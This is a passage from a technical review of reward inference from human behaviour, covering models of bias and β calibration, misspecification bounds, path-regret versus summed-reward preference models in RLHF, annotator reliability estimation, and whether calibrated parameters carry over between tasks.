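The true model did better in these simulations because a bias can carry information. Chan, Critch and Dragan compared biased agents with perfectly rational ones in *Human irrationality*, from which Ghosal and colleagues took their biases. The observer had the correct model of each agent. They tried eight kinds of irrationality, including Boltzmann noise, in small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, some degree of irrationality revealed the reward better than rational behavior did. The exception was a distortion in how large gains and losses seem. Because the comparison uses the most informative degree of each kind, it shows that irrationality can help an observer, but not that people's usual biases do.

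In a driving simulation, a driver wants to merge into the right lane, where two slower cars are traveling, while keeping up speed. The observer has to decide among four reward functions that differ in how much the driver cares about speed, which takes two bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars however much they cared about speed, so their behavior revealed almost nothing. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake the front car if they cared enough about speed and otherwise merged, so their behavior revealed 1.0 and 0.8 bits respectively.

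More information about the reward doesn't always reduce regret much. Using a different inference method, Chan and colleagues also measured how well the car drove when it planned for the inferred reward. On a scale where 1 is optimal and 0 is driving straight at a constant speed, it scored 0.94 for the three-step driver, 0.98 for the five-step driver and 0.86 for the seven-step driver. The last score is fairly high partly because the search for rewards began at the true ones, and probably also because different reward functions lead to much the same driving on this stretch of road. Elsewhere, the differences between reward functions might matter more.

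Ignoring a person's bias can make reward inference worse than not using their behavior at all. When Chan and colleagues assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10, inference from biased behavior was often worse than keeping the prior probabilities. They didn't fit β, so some of this harm may come from overconfidence rather than the missing bias. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong degree often worked much better than assuming Boltzmann noise. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed limit on steps, was better. A modest calibration phase could therefore be worth running even if it only identified the kind of bias and its rough strength.

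### How much a small error in the model can matter

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate a model of a person has to be. It first shows that when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel, for any model and any set of demonstrations there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest error possible. Hong and colleagues construct this person by changing the model's probabilities only at the actions in the data. Such a person would often turn the wheel to exactly 31.7 degrees but hardly ever to 31.6 or 31.8, and Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely.

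Their second answer assumes that the log-likelihood curves downward by at least some amount c as the assumed reward moves away from its best-fitting value. Then

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence,

where the divergence compares the person's behavior with the model's predictions under the true reward. A better model therefore guarantees a smaller maximum error.

The size of c explains why a close fit was not enough in the γ = 0.1 case. For a choice between two options, c is at most β²/4, so the factor 2/c is at least 8 when the model's β is 1 and at least 800 when it is 0.1. A low fitted β can bring the model's predictions very close to a biased person's behavior while making the guarantee about the reward almost useless.

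The guarantee is also loose for particular biases. For short-sightedness, Hong and colleagues prove that the divergence is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)],

where γ̃ is the assumed discount factor and γ* is the person's. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed factor of 0.9 and a true one of 0.8, the limit is 40. A model that gave all four actions equal probability could never have a divergence above ln 4, or about 1.4. The formula is useful for showing that the limit shrinks with the error in γ, but not for predicting how large the error in the reward will be.

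Hong and colleagues' experiments give more practical reassurance. In grids where the unknown was the value of a distant goal, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the bias. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the researchers blended more of the imitation program into a near-optimal model, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. But the imitation program also stood in for the true person, so adding more of it moved the model straight toward the truth, and the unknown was a single number. These results don't guarantee that inference will improve when a researcher corrects one part of a model but leaves another part wrong.

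Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic than Hong and colleagues. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they warn that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. The two groups disagree mostly about what the observer already knows. Suppose a reward function gives someone 0.9 points now and takes away 1 point on the next step. At γ = 0.9, the two cancel, so an observer who assumes that discount factor can't tell whether the true reward function contains many such pairs. At γ = 0.5, each pair is worth 0.4 points, and the pairs could change which policy is best. Skalse and Abate allow for every reward function of this sort, while Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, which is reasonable if the only unknown is where a landing pad is.

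*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) also states exactly which errors in the Boltzmann model are harmless when data are unlimited. An observer who needs the right ranking of all policies can be wrong only about β. An observer who needs only the best policy can apply the model to anyone who, in every situation, takes the best action more often than any other. Someone who gets distracted at random meets this condition, but the short-sighted person does not, because they pick the worse option 70% of the time.

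Errors in β alone are comparatively mild. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a person whose noise differs from the assumed level as having a rescaled reward. The person's behavior then falls short of the learner's assumed standard by an amount that grows at most with the square of the relative error, so the upper bound for a 10% error is 1/25 of the bound for a 50% error.

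Assuming less about the person avoids some of these errors, but may reveal less about the rewards. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* considers an observer who assumes only that a learner's average regret eventually shrinks to zero. That observer can find the learner's best action but has no guarantee of recovering how much better it is than the others. If the observer makes the stronger assumption that the learner is approaching Boltzmann behavior with a known β, they can also recover the sizes of the rewards, once their total is fixed.

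Even the right model of a person's bias may not be enough to infer their rewards. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate study people who discount hyperbolically, marking rewards down steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. They show that these people's behavior generally doesn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. Chan and colleagues' more encouraging results come from choosing among 64 reward functions, whereas Skalse and Abate's result allows for any reward function.

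### Testing the choice model where the reward is known

On a target task, a researcher can check whether a model predicts the person's choices, but Rawat and Rust note that a model that passes may still mispredict what the person will do when circumstances change. On calibration tasks, the researcher can check the model's assumptions directly, beginning with Skalse and Abate's condition that the person should choose the best option more often than any other. The condition has to hold for each kind of choice, and an average can hide a failure. In the half-and-half row of the first table, the person picks the better option 65% of the time overall but only 30% of the time when it is far away.

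Once a check reveals a bias, known rewards can also show what form it takes. One candidate is a fixed pull toward near options, written η:

log odds of picking the near option = η + β × (near reward − far reward).

With η = 3.23 and β = 1.19, the formula exactly matches how often the short-sighted person picks each option, both when the near option is worth 1 and the far one 3, and when the values are swapped. But for a third pair, with the near option worth 1 and the far one 6, it predicts that the person will pick the near one 6% of the time, and they pick it 42% of the time. In twenty choices, the researcher would expect about one near pick under the fixed pull and eight under the discount, which is usually enough to tell them apart. The researcher can't run this test on a target task, because the far option's value is unknown there and they could always explain the extra near picks by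 lowering it.

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) uses the same formula for comparisons but lets η and β differ from question to question. People notice some differences easily, such as the length of an answer, and others only with effort, such as a subtle error. An even split of votes may therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that voters missed the difference between them. Xing proves that any set of reward values can fit any set of comparisons if η is free to vary, so more votes of the same kind can't show which values are right. With assigned rewards, a researcher can vary the reward gap between answers within one kind of question and estimate both η and β.

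Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority choice in every comparison is correct. Suppose A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. People pick A over both B and C 60% of the time, but pick B over C 88% of the time because that difference is easy to see. With equal numbers of each comparison, the Boltzmann model with a single β ranks B first, because B's large margin over C raises its score. Skalse and Abate's more favorable result doesn't apply because it requires a model that can reproduce any pattern of behavior, and no set of scores in this model can reproduce these three percentages.

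Researchers can detect this failure without knowing the rewards. If the Boltzmann model with one β is right, the log odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Here they add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing applied this kind of test to 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. These inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the log odds, compared with the 2.5% expected from chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention could be the cause, but Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people on different questions could be too.

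The test can't detect any bias that is consistent with some set of scores. If voters add half a point to every long answer, their log odds will still sum to zero around every loop, and the model will infer that they value length. Calibration would expose the mistake, because the researcher could assign a reward that doesn't depend on length and see whether voters still favored longer answers.

The most direct check is to hide an assigned reward function from the system, have the system infer it from the person's choices, and measure the regret. Ghosal and colleagues' user study did this when it held out one of five reward functions. The same procedure would have revealed the problem at γ = 0.1, which their two measures did not detect. It also lets researchers choose between models of a bias by how well each one recovers rewards. Predictive accuracy is a poor substitute, as Shah and colleagues'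 experiments showed. However, the hidden reward functions have to vary in ways that bring out the bias.

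## Preference comparisons made under a reward people were taught

Developers train language models on the same kind of votes that Xing analyzed. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model produces two answers to a prompt, and a person, usually called an annotator, picks the better one. The developer uses a large set of these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, and then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Roboticists do much the same with pairs of short paths or video clips.

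Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make all the choices most probable under the two-option Boltzmann formula, usually with β set to 1 for everyone. A wrong β would only rescale the scores if all annotators were equally reliable, but the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. A common remedy is to give each annotator a personal β, though this still assumes that the person is equally reliable on every question. Estimating a personal β also requires a calibration reward, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out.

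Agreement between annotators can't replace the calibration reward. In one project on summarizing text, according to Kaufmann and colleagues, researchers agreed about 73% of the time. Two people would agree that often if each picked the better summary 84% of the time, with independent errors, or if neither made mistakes but 84% of the population preferred one summary and 16% preferred the other.

### A delivery van with a price list

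In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people a reward function before asking them to compare paths. Participants, recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, learned the rules for driving a delivery van on a 10×10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep lost $50, and either one ended the trip. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. Each coin added $1 and each roadblock subtracted $1. Participants drove the van through practice maps that each taught one or two of these rules, then drove it twice on the map used in the study. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of paths, most of them three moves long.

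The researchers were less interested in the size of β than in what β should multiply. Most work on RLHF assumes that people compare the total reward collected along each path. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead compare how far each path falls short of the best the van could have done. They call this shortfall regret. It belongs to the path being judged, not to an assistant acting on an inferred reward, so "path regret" is a safer name for it here. When moves have certain outcomes,

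path regret = V(start) − [reward along the path + V(end)],

where V is the most the van can still earn from a given square.

Suppose the van is five moves from its destination on ordinary road, so the most it can earn is $46. One path takes it two moves closer and the other two moves further away. Most people would surely pick the first, but both paths cost $2, so someone who compares summed rewards should be indifferent. The van can still earn $48 after the first path but only $44 after the second, so the path regrets are $0 and $4.

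Knox and colleagues fitted a scale for each model, which amounts to fitting β with the reward known, and tested the models on choices left out of the fit. The average log loss per choice was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for path regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The models therefore typically gave the participant's answer a probability of 54% and 56%, compared with 50% for guessing. The gains look small partly because participants could answer "same", and no model can beat guessing on those answers.

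A more flexible model, with a separate weight for each part of the formula, reduced the penalty to 0.55. Its weights were 0.34 per dollar for the reward along the path, 0.32 for the value of the last square and −0.18 for the value of the first. In the example, these weights predict that 78% of people pick the path toward the destination. Participants evidently cared about where a path led almost as much as about what it earned. They gave the starting square only about half the weight that path regret requires, so they tended to credit a path for starting on a high-value square.

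These fits cover only 50 of the 143 participants, who made 1,812 choices. Knox and colleagues dropped 58 people for poor answers to a comprehension test and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. The second exclusion is a problem for using the fitted scale as a β, because it removes people for making the errors that β is supposed to measure. It also discards evidence about the Boltzmann formula. At 0.34 per dollar, people should almost never make a mistake that loses around $50, yet 35 of the 85 who passed the comprehension test did. Knox and colleagues found that allowing for a constant chance of a random answer didn't improve the fit, and the exclusions are probably part of the reason.

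Participants were also paid $5 whatever they chose. By Smith's standard for induced value, the van's dollars were therefore imaginary, so we can't be sure how much participants cared about them.

The researchers then hid the price list from the learning program, had it infer the rewards from the choices, and scored the resulting driving by the true rewards. With about 180 choices or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 choices, path regret did so more often. This comparison overstates how well summed reward performs, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help it. Without that batch, summed reward always produced worse driving than random moves.

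When two paths have the same number of moves, adding a constant to the reward for every move changes both sums equally. Choices between them therefore can't show whether a move costs a dollar or earns one. The difference matters because a van that earns a dollar per move should drive around forever and avoid its destination. Path regret doesn't have this problem, since the constant changes which moves are best. The extra comparisons included paths that ended after different numbers of moves, which reveals the cost of a move.

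Knox and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, choices based on path regret identify the best policies even if people make no errors, whereas choices based on summed reward may not. Suppose a person can choose between a safe option worth nothing and a gamble with equal chances of winning a prize and losing $10. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is $11 but not if it is $9. With either prize, a person who judges by summed reward and never errs will rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. An observer could tell the prizes apart only from how often people err, which requires the errors to follow the Boltzmann formula. A person who judges by path regret would prefer taking the gamble when the prize is $11 and declining it when the prize is $9.

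### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to fit a preference model rather than calibrating the model to fit them. They taught all participants the van's rewards, then tried to get some to compare paths by summed reward and others by path regret. They did not try to influence how the control group compared paths.

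In each cell below, the first entry shows whether participants' choices fitted the intended model better than the control group's did, and the second shows whether the program learned better rewards from those choices.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Summed reward | Path regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the figure beside each path | 39–43 | Yes / better | Yes / better |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Yes / worse | Yes / better |
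| Taught it on the van, then tested on a spaceship | 10 | Yes / better | No / better |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes / better | Not significantly / better |

The display needs the true rewards, so it can't be used on a real target task, but teaching can. The spaceship test is the relevant test of teaching because it used a different-looking game with different rewards. The habit of adding up rewards carried over to it, but the habit of calculating path regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, and people in the path-regret group did report more trouble concentrating. There was also less room for improvement, because even without training, people's choices on the spaceship task fitted path regret better than the choices of the group trained to add up rewards fitted summed reward.

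The rewards learned for path regret improved on the spaceship task even though the choices didn't fit the model any better, which is hard to explain. This result supports only weak conclusions, because each group had ten people and there was no significance test on the learned rewards.

An experimenter who fits β under one question wording and then collects target comparisons under another may be measuring two different kinds of judgment. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people toward summed reward. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would judge paths by expected outcomes, but the question significantly shifted them toward path regret.

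An experimenter could combine training and calibration by training people first and then measuring their remaining errors. The risk is that training teaches people to report something other than what they want. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change how people use their reward function without changing the function itself. They could check this in their experiments because they had assigned the rewards. If annotators learned to judge conversations by immediate outcomes and then preferred the more flattering one, nobody could check whether their reward function had stayed the same.

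The choice between the two quantities hardly matters yet for most language models, because annotators usually compare single answers rather than long sequences of actions. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) as showing that the main method of fine-tuning language models on preferences follows from either assumption. The choice should matter more as developers train on longer conversations and tasks.

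### What a right answer would be for text

A van's path has a price, but it is less obvious what would make one answer to a prompt better than another by a known amount. That depends on why the developer is asking annotators to compare them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, who may extend the designers' own judgment, provide evidence about facts, or have the authority to decide, for instance as representatives of the public. An annotator who extends the designers' judgment can be wrong by the designers' standard, and one who provides evidence can be wrong about the facts. If annotators have authority over a question, their answers can only be checked against what they would say when judging at their best.

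Some developers already hold annotators to the designers' standard. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Ouyang and colleagues, who trained a language model to follow instructions, selected annotators partly by how well they agreed with researchers' labels. The selected annotators agreed with each other about 73% of the time. This selection process resembles calibration because it tests people on items with an agreed answer and then relies on their judgments elsewhere. But it screens people instead of estimating a β, and people can fail it because their tastes differ from the researchers' as well as because they are careless.

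Factual items avoid that problem. An experimenter could pair correct answers with incorrect ones, count how often each annotator picks the correct one, and weight their votes on contested questions accordingly. However, these items don't have a known reward. If an annotator picks the correct answer 90% of the time, the log odds are 2.2, which is β multiplied by the difference in reward between the two answers. Nobody has assigned that difference a value, so factual items can at best show how reliable annotators are relative to each other.

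Even the relative figures may not apply to matters of taste. Suppose Ana picks the correct answer to history questions 90% of the time and Ben, who knows little history, does so 60% of the time. The ratio of their log odds makes Ana look 5.4 times as reliable. Now suppose each picks the friendlier of two answers 80% of the time. A system that applied the ratio would infer that Ben values friendliness 5.4 times as much as Ana does. If it assumed that they shared one reward function, it would instead give Ben's votes on tone far too little weight, because he doesn't need to know any history to know which tone he likes.

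The error can also go in the opposite direction. An annotator who looks up every fact will be almost perfect on factual items but may still waver between two poems. Some errors on factual items are also systematic. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a finding that people favor assertive answers over factual ones because facts are hard to check without outside help. That preference might be weaker or absent when people compare recipes.

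A closer equivalent of the van's price list would be an assigned scoring rule for text. For example, an annotator could compare replies to a customer under instructions that a reply earns two points for each question it answers and loses one for each unnecessary paragraph. The experimenter would then know the difference in score between any two replies, and could vary it and fit β. But the annotator would still be counting instead of judging, so the fitted β would probably describe some kinds of feedback, such as checking an answer against a list of requirements, better than others.

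Another option is to use people's own earlier answers as the standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes scoring annotators by whether they give the same answer at different times, under different wordings and with the options in a different order, then giving less weight to inconsistent annotators. This works on matters of taste, but it still confounds carelessness with weak preference. Someone who picks one answer 90% of the time will repeat a choice 82% of the time, compared with 58% for someone who picks it 70% of the time, and either carelessness or a weak preference could explain the lower figure. Someone who always picks the longer answer will also get a perfect score, whether or not they would defend that habit.

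### Estimating reliability without a known goal

Most recent methods infer reliability from the preference data, and each needs some other assumption to take the place of the known goal.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that every comparison has one true answer, which nobody observes. The method alternates between estimating the true answers and estimating each annotator's error rates until the two sets of estimates are consistent. The votes alone can't rule out that every estimated answer is reversed, so the method has to assume that annotators are mostly right. If most annotators share an error, the method will therefore treat that error as the true answer.

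*PEBS* (2026) corrects for differences in how annotators use a 0 to 100 scale, such as when one person gives an 80 to an answer that another would give a 60. It estimates a correction for each annotator and pulls it toward the group's average. This is sensible when an annotator has given few scores, if annotators are alike enough for the average to be a good guess.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* models β as a weighted sum of the annotator's personal characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models, and fits the weights together with the rewards. To separate the two, it fixes the weight on one characteristic at 1, which sets the scale by convention.

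The researchers applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of conversations with language models rated by 1,500 people in 75 countries. The fitted β was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, and 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, than for the baseline groups. Fluent English made a difference of only 0.01. The confidence intervals are very narrow, and in simulations where the model's assumptions held, such intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

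These numbers measure rationality only if everyone shares one reward function. Suppose everyone picks the kind of answer they like 90% of the time, and that 90% of people in one age group like short answers, compared with 70% in another, while the rest like long ones. The first group will pick the short answer 82% of the time and the second 66% of the time. If the model gives short answers the higher reward, it will assign the first group a β more than twice as high, even though both groups are equally careful. An individual who likes long answers would get a negative β, which is interpreted under this method as non-expert or even adversarial behavior. Comparisons under an assigned scoring rule could show whether the older annotators make fewer errors.

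The paper's practical test compares ways to pick the best of several answers after the reward model is fitted. Choosing the answer with the highest lower confidence limit, instead of the highest estimated reward, gave better results in 17 of 20 comparisons, as scored by a separate reward model. This supports taking uncertainty into account but doesn't show that the fitted β is accurate. The paper also doesn't compare language models trained with the fitted β to those trained with β = 1.

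Horter and colleagues, who lower β when a language model judges that a choice reflects a cognitive bias, do compare their method with a fixed β. Using simulated annotators, they trained language models on questions with a known correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The table shows how often the trained models answered correctly, compared with 42.4% before this training.

| Biased choices per correct choice | β fixed at 1 | β varies with suspected bias |
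|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased choices for each correct one, the researchers also tried fixed β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and all did about as badly as 1. We should expect this because a fixed β only rescales the scores, so the biased choices still outweigh the correct one. For the correct answer to come out ahead, the correct choice needs more than three times the β of each biased choice.

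The identifying assumption is that the judge can recognize bias. For the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the method was over 80 percentage points more accurate than a fixed β. For the four kinds that the judge identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. Every question in these tests had a right answer, so calling a choice biased was either correct or incorrect. On matters of taste, the judge could mistake an unusual preference for a bias, and the method would then discount the people whose preferences the developer knows least about. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism but argue that they reinterpret choices only where psychologists have established that people err.

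People can also be reliable about one aspect of a task and not about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. Merker and colleagues give each feature i of the task its own β:

P(demonstration) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ),

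where φᵢ is the amount of the feature in the demonstration and θᵢ is how much the person cares about it. If the laptop's term is near zero, the person may not mind where the arm goes, or may mind but not have been paying attention.

The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. To decide what counts as a lot, Merker and colleagues simulate robots with known rewards, some of which depend on the feature and some of which don't, and record how much the feature varies in each case. This calibration phase uses programs instead of people. The robot then tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In simulation and in a study with people and a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or collecting more demonstrations.

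Real people are probably less steady than the simulated robots, so a feature they care about may vary enough to look neglected. At first, this only leads the robot to ask an unnecessary question. It matters more after the robot has asked, because the method assumes that the person is now attending to the feature and treats any remaining variation as a sign of indifference. Someone who wants the arm to stay away from the laptop but can't hold it steady would look indifferent. The experimenter could measure this unsteadiness by assigning that person a distance to keep and recording how far they stray from it.

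## Whether calibrated parameters carry over to other tasks

An experimenter who measures how far someone strays from an assigned distance to a laptop learns something useful only if the person strays about as far when keeping a distance of their own choosing. Freezing a parameter always relies on transfer of this kind. The target task can differ from the calibration task in at least five ways:

- The reward changes while the environment stays the same, as when a red tile is worth a different number of points.
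- The environment changes, as when a driver moves to a new course.
- The type of task changes, as when someone calibrated on a points game goes on to judge essays.
- Time passes.
- The goal becomes the person's own instead of one the experimenter assigned.

Holding β fixed after calibration works only if its numerical value stays the same when the task changes. Many studies report only that people who are careful on one task tend to be careful on another. This helps rank people by how careful they are, but it doesn't give the value of β needed to convert their choices into differences in reward.

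### New rewards and new environments

The evidence that calibrated parameters carry over is strongest when the task changes only slightly. In Ghosal and colleagues' study, a β fitted under four lists of points lowered regret under a fifth, and MIND MELD's corrections helped on a new course that resembled the old ones. But in both studies, the new task was probably about as hard as the calibration tasks.

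In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) varied difficulty across 2,416 games, recording 93,460 choices by 4,673 people. In each game, two players chose between two options at the same time, and a table showed how many points each player would earn for every combination of choices. Participants played 20 games without feedback and were paid one cent per point for one game picked at random. The rules and the screen stayed the same throughout, so changing games was much like changing the reward in a fixed environment.

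Zhu and colleagues used the two-option Boltzmann formula with expected utility in place of reward, and wrote η for β. Expected utility depends on what the player thinks the opponent will do. A level-1 player assumes the opponent picks at random, a level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1, and so on. The player may also expect the opponent to be more or less noisy.

The researchers scored each model on a scale from random guessing (0%) to a neural network that predicted choices directly from the payoffs (100%). Perfectly rational play scored 22%. A level-1 model with a single η for all games scored 82%. A level-2 model scored 96% when a network used each game's payoffs to set both the player's own η and the η the player expected of the opponent. Letting the depth of reasoning vary between games as well raised the score only to 97%.

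Depth may vary more than that last point suggests. A player who expects the opponent to choose almost at random will reply much as a level-1 player would, so variation in the expected η can account for some of the variation in depth. On average, the fitted η was 9.28 for players' own choices and 1.09 for the choices they expected from opponents.

To learn what makes a game hard, Zhu and colleagues looked for features of the payoffs that predicted η. The main ones were whether the game's equilibrium (a pair of choices where neither player would gain by changing only their own) also gives high payoffs, how many steps of reasoning it takes to find that equilibrium, and excess dissimilarity, which Enke and Shubatt also used in their lottery complexity index. They combined the features into an index and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. In games with a high index, choices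 depended less on the difference in expected utility, as a lower β implies. People also took longer over these games and felt less sure of their choices, though the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.24.

Some of this apparent noise may reflect preferences. The index includes how unequal the two players' payoffs are, and someone who gives up a few points to spare the other player a bad result hasn't made a mistake. Still, the jump from 82% to 96% is hard to reconcile with one β per person, even across games that differ only in the numbers in their payoff tables.

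### Calibrating a function instead of a number

An experimenter could instead measure how β depends on features of the task, then freeze that relationship. A simple version is

β = k × exp(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …),

where the x's are features of the task, the w's are weights that everyone shares, and k is a multiplier for the individual. The experimenter fits the weights on many people and many tasks with assigned rewards. A new user then needs only enough calibration to estimate k, much as a new driver in MIND MELD needs only a personal vector.

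Suppose that a typical person's β is 2 on tasks that take one step of reasoning and halves with every further step. A new user has β̂ = 3 on one-step tasks, so k is 1.5 times the typical value. For a three-step target task, the formula gives β = 0.75. If the user picks A over B 70% of the time on that task, the inferred gap is 0.85/0.75 ≈ 1.13 points. Keeping β at 3 would have given 0.28 points, a quarter as much.

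Many features depend on the reward, which is unknown on a target task. Zhu and colleagues could calculate their index because they had set the payoffs. On a target task, the system has to calculate a separate β for each candidate reward function. A false candidate can then remain plausible if it makes the task look hard, because choices that conflict with it can be explained as mistakes.

For example, suppose that A is better by one point under the true reward function and B is better by one point under a false one. If β is 2 under both, a single pick of A favors the true function by 7.4 to 1. If the false function implies a harder task with β = 0.2, the same pick favors the true one by only 2 to 1, because someone doing a hard task might well have picked A by mistake. This is a milder version of the problem with joint estimation, in which a wrong reward function can still fit the data if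 the choices that contradict it are treated as careless mistakes. Features that don't depend on the reward, such as a time limit, the number of options or the type of controls, avoid the problem and are probably the best to start with.

The formula also assumes that a person who is 1.5 times as reliable as others on one task is 1.5 times as reliable on another. Studies that measure the same people on several tasks can test this assumption.

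### Three learning tasks, one group of people

In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022), Eckstein, Master and colleagues gave 291 people aged 8 to 30 three learning tasks in one session. In the first, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred, and a correct answer earned a reward 70% of the time. In the second, one of two boxes had a 75% chance of containing a gold coin, and the coins moved to the other box at unpredictable moments. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each of several pictures, and every correct answer earned a reward.

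The researchers fitted a learning model to each task. In these models, the person keeps an estimate of each option's value and updates it after every outcome. The learning rate sets the size of each update, and decision noise, usually written as 1/β, sets how loosely choices follow the estimates.

The table shows how well each parameter on one task predicted the same parameter on another. A value of 0.28 means that, allowing for age, a person one standard deviation above average on one task was 0.28 standard deviations above average on the other. Asterisks mark statistically significant results, and dashes mark pairs for which the models gave no comparison.

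| Parameter | Butterflies and boxes | Butterflies and pictures | Boxes and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision noise | 0.28* | 0.19* | 0.04 |
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.13* | 0.23* | −0.07 |
| Learning rate after no reward | – | – | −0.12 |
| Forgetting | – | 0.10 | – |

Decision noise carried over better than the other parameters, but only weakly and only between the more similar tasks. Imprecise estimates do not fully explain the weak agreement. Eckstein and colleagues simulated people who kept the same parameters on every task, then fitted the simulated data in the same way as the real data. The estimates agreed more closely across tasks for the simulated people than for the real participants, and for decision noise this difference was significant in two of the three pairs of tasks.

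The absolute values agreed much less. Average decision noise was 0.095 on the butterfly task and 0.33 on the box task, which correspond to β values of about 10.5 and 3. The learning rate after a reward averaged 0.22 for butterflies, 0.77 for boxes and 0.07 for pictures. Every parameter varied more between tasks than between people.

By these figures, someone whose noise on the butterfly task is one standard deviation above average has a β of about 9.6 there. Reusing that value for the box task would be wrong by a factor of more than three. The average for the box task gives β = 3.0, and adjusting it for this person's butterfly result gives 2.7. Nearly all the accuracy comes from knowing how people in general behave on the box task. A researcher who can't calibrate every user on a task close to the target may therefore do better to calibrate other people on such a task than to calibrate the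 user on a less similar one.

Learning tasks may exaggerate the problem. When coins move between boxes without warning, it makes sense to check the other box now and then, but the model treats these checks as noise. In most calibration tasks for reward inference, the experimenter tells people the rewards, so they have no reason to explore. Learning rates also differed in ways that suited the tasks, since quick updating helps when the coins keep moving.

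The mismatch extends beyond these three tasks. The meta-analysis *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals* combined parameters from many studies and found that the source study consistently affected every parameter. It suggests establishing norms for each task, which would provide the averages required for the calculation above.

### Depth of reasoning in two families of games

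A planner can have parameters other than β, such as how many steps of reasoning the person carries out. In *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014) tested whether this depth is a stable trait of the person. They had 116 students at Ohio State University play ten games from two families, without feedback.

In the simplest undercutting game, each player picks a number from 1 to 7. A player wins $10 from the other by picking 4 when the other picks a higher number, or by picking exactly one less than the other's number when that number is 4 or lower. Someone who expects a random opponent should pick 4, someone who expects a 4 should pick 3, and so on, so a single choice shows the player's level. In the guessing games, each player picks a number within a permitted range and tries to match a set multiple of the other's guess, such as 0.7 times that guess.

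The table shows how often a player had the same level in two games or families, and how often the order of two players stayed the same or reversed. The last two columns exclude pairs of players who tied in either game.

| Comparison | Same level | Expected by chance | Order kept | Order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between undercutting games | 57.6% | 26.3% | 45.3% | 13.2% |
| Between guessing games | 34.7% | 31.1% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
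| Between the two families | 27.3% | 29.4% | 22.7% | 25.0% |

A student's level on undercutting games predicted their level on another undercutting game fairly well, but predicted their level on guessing games no better than chance. Tests of intelligence and memory didn't generally predict levels either.

Georganas and colleagues suggest that people have several ways of approaching an unfamiliar game, and that undercutting games prompt step-by-step reasoning while guessing games often do not. If so, the measured level correctly described one method, but the students dropped that method when the game changed. Instructions may matter too. In an earlier study of guessing games with longer instructions and a test of understanding, players kept the same level 41.9% of the time. People who are carefully taught how to think about a task during calibration may therefore plan more consistently than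 they would untaught.

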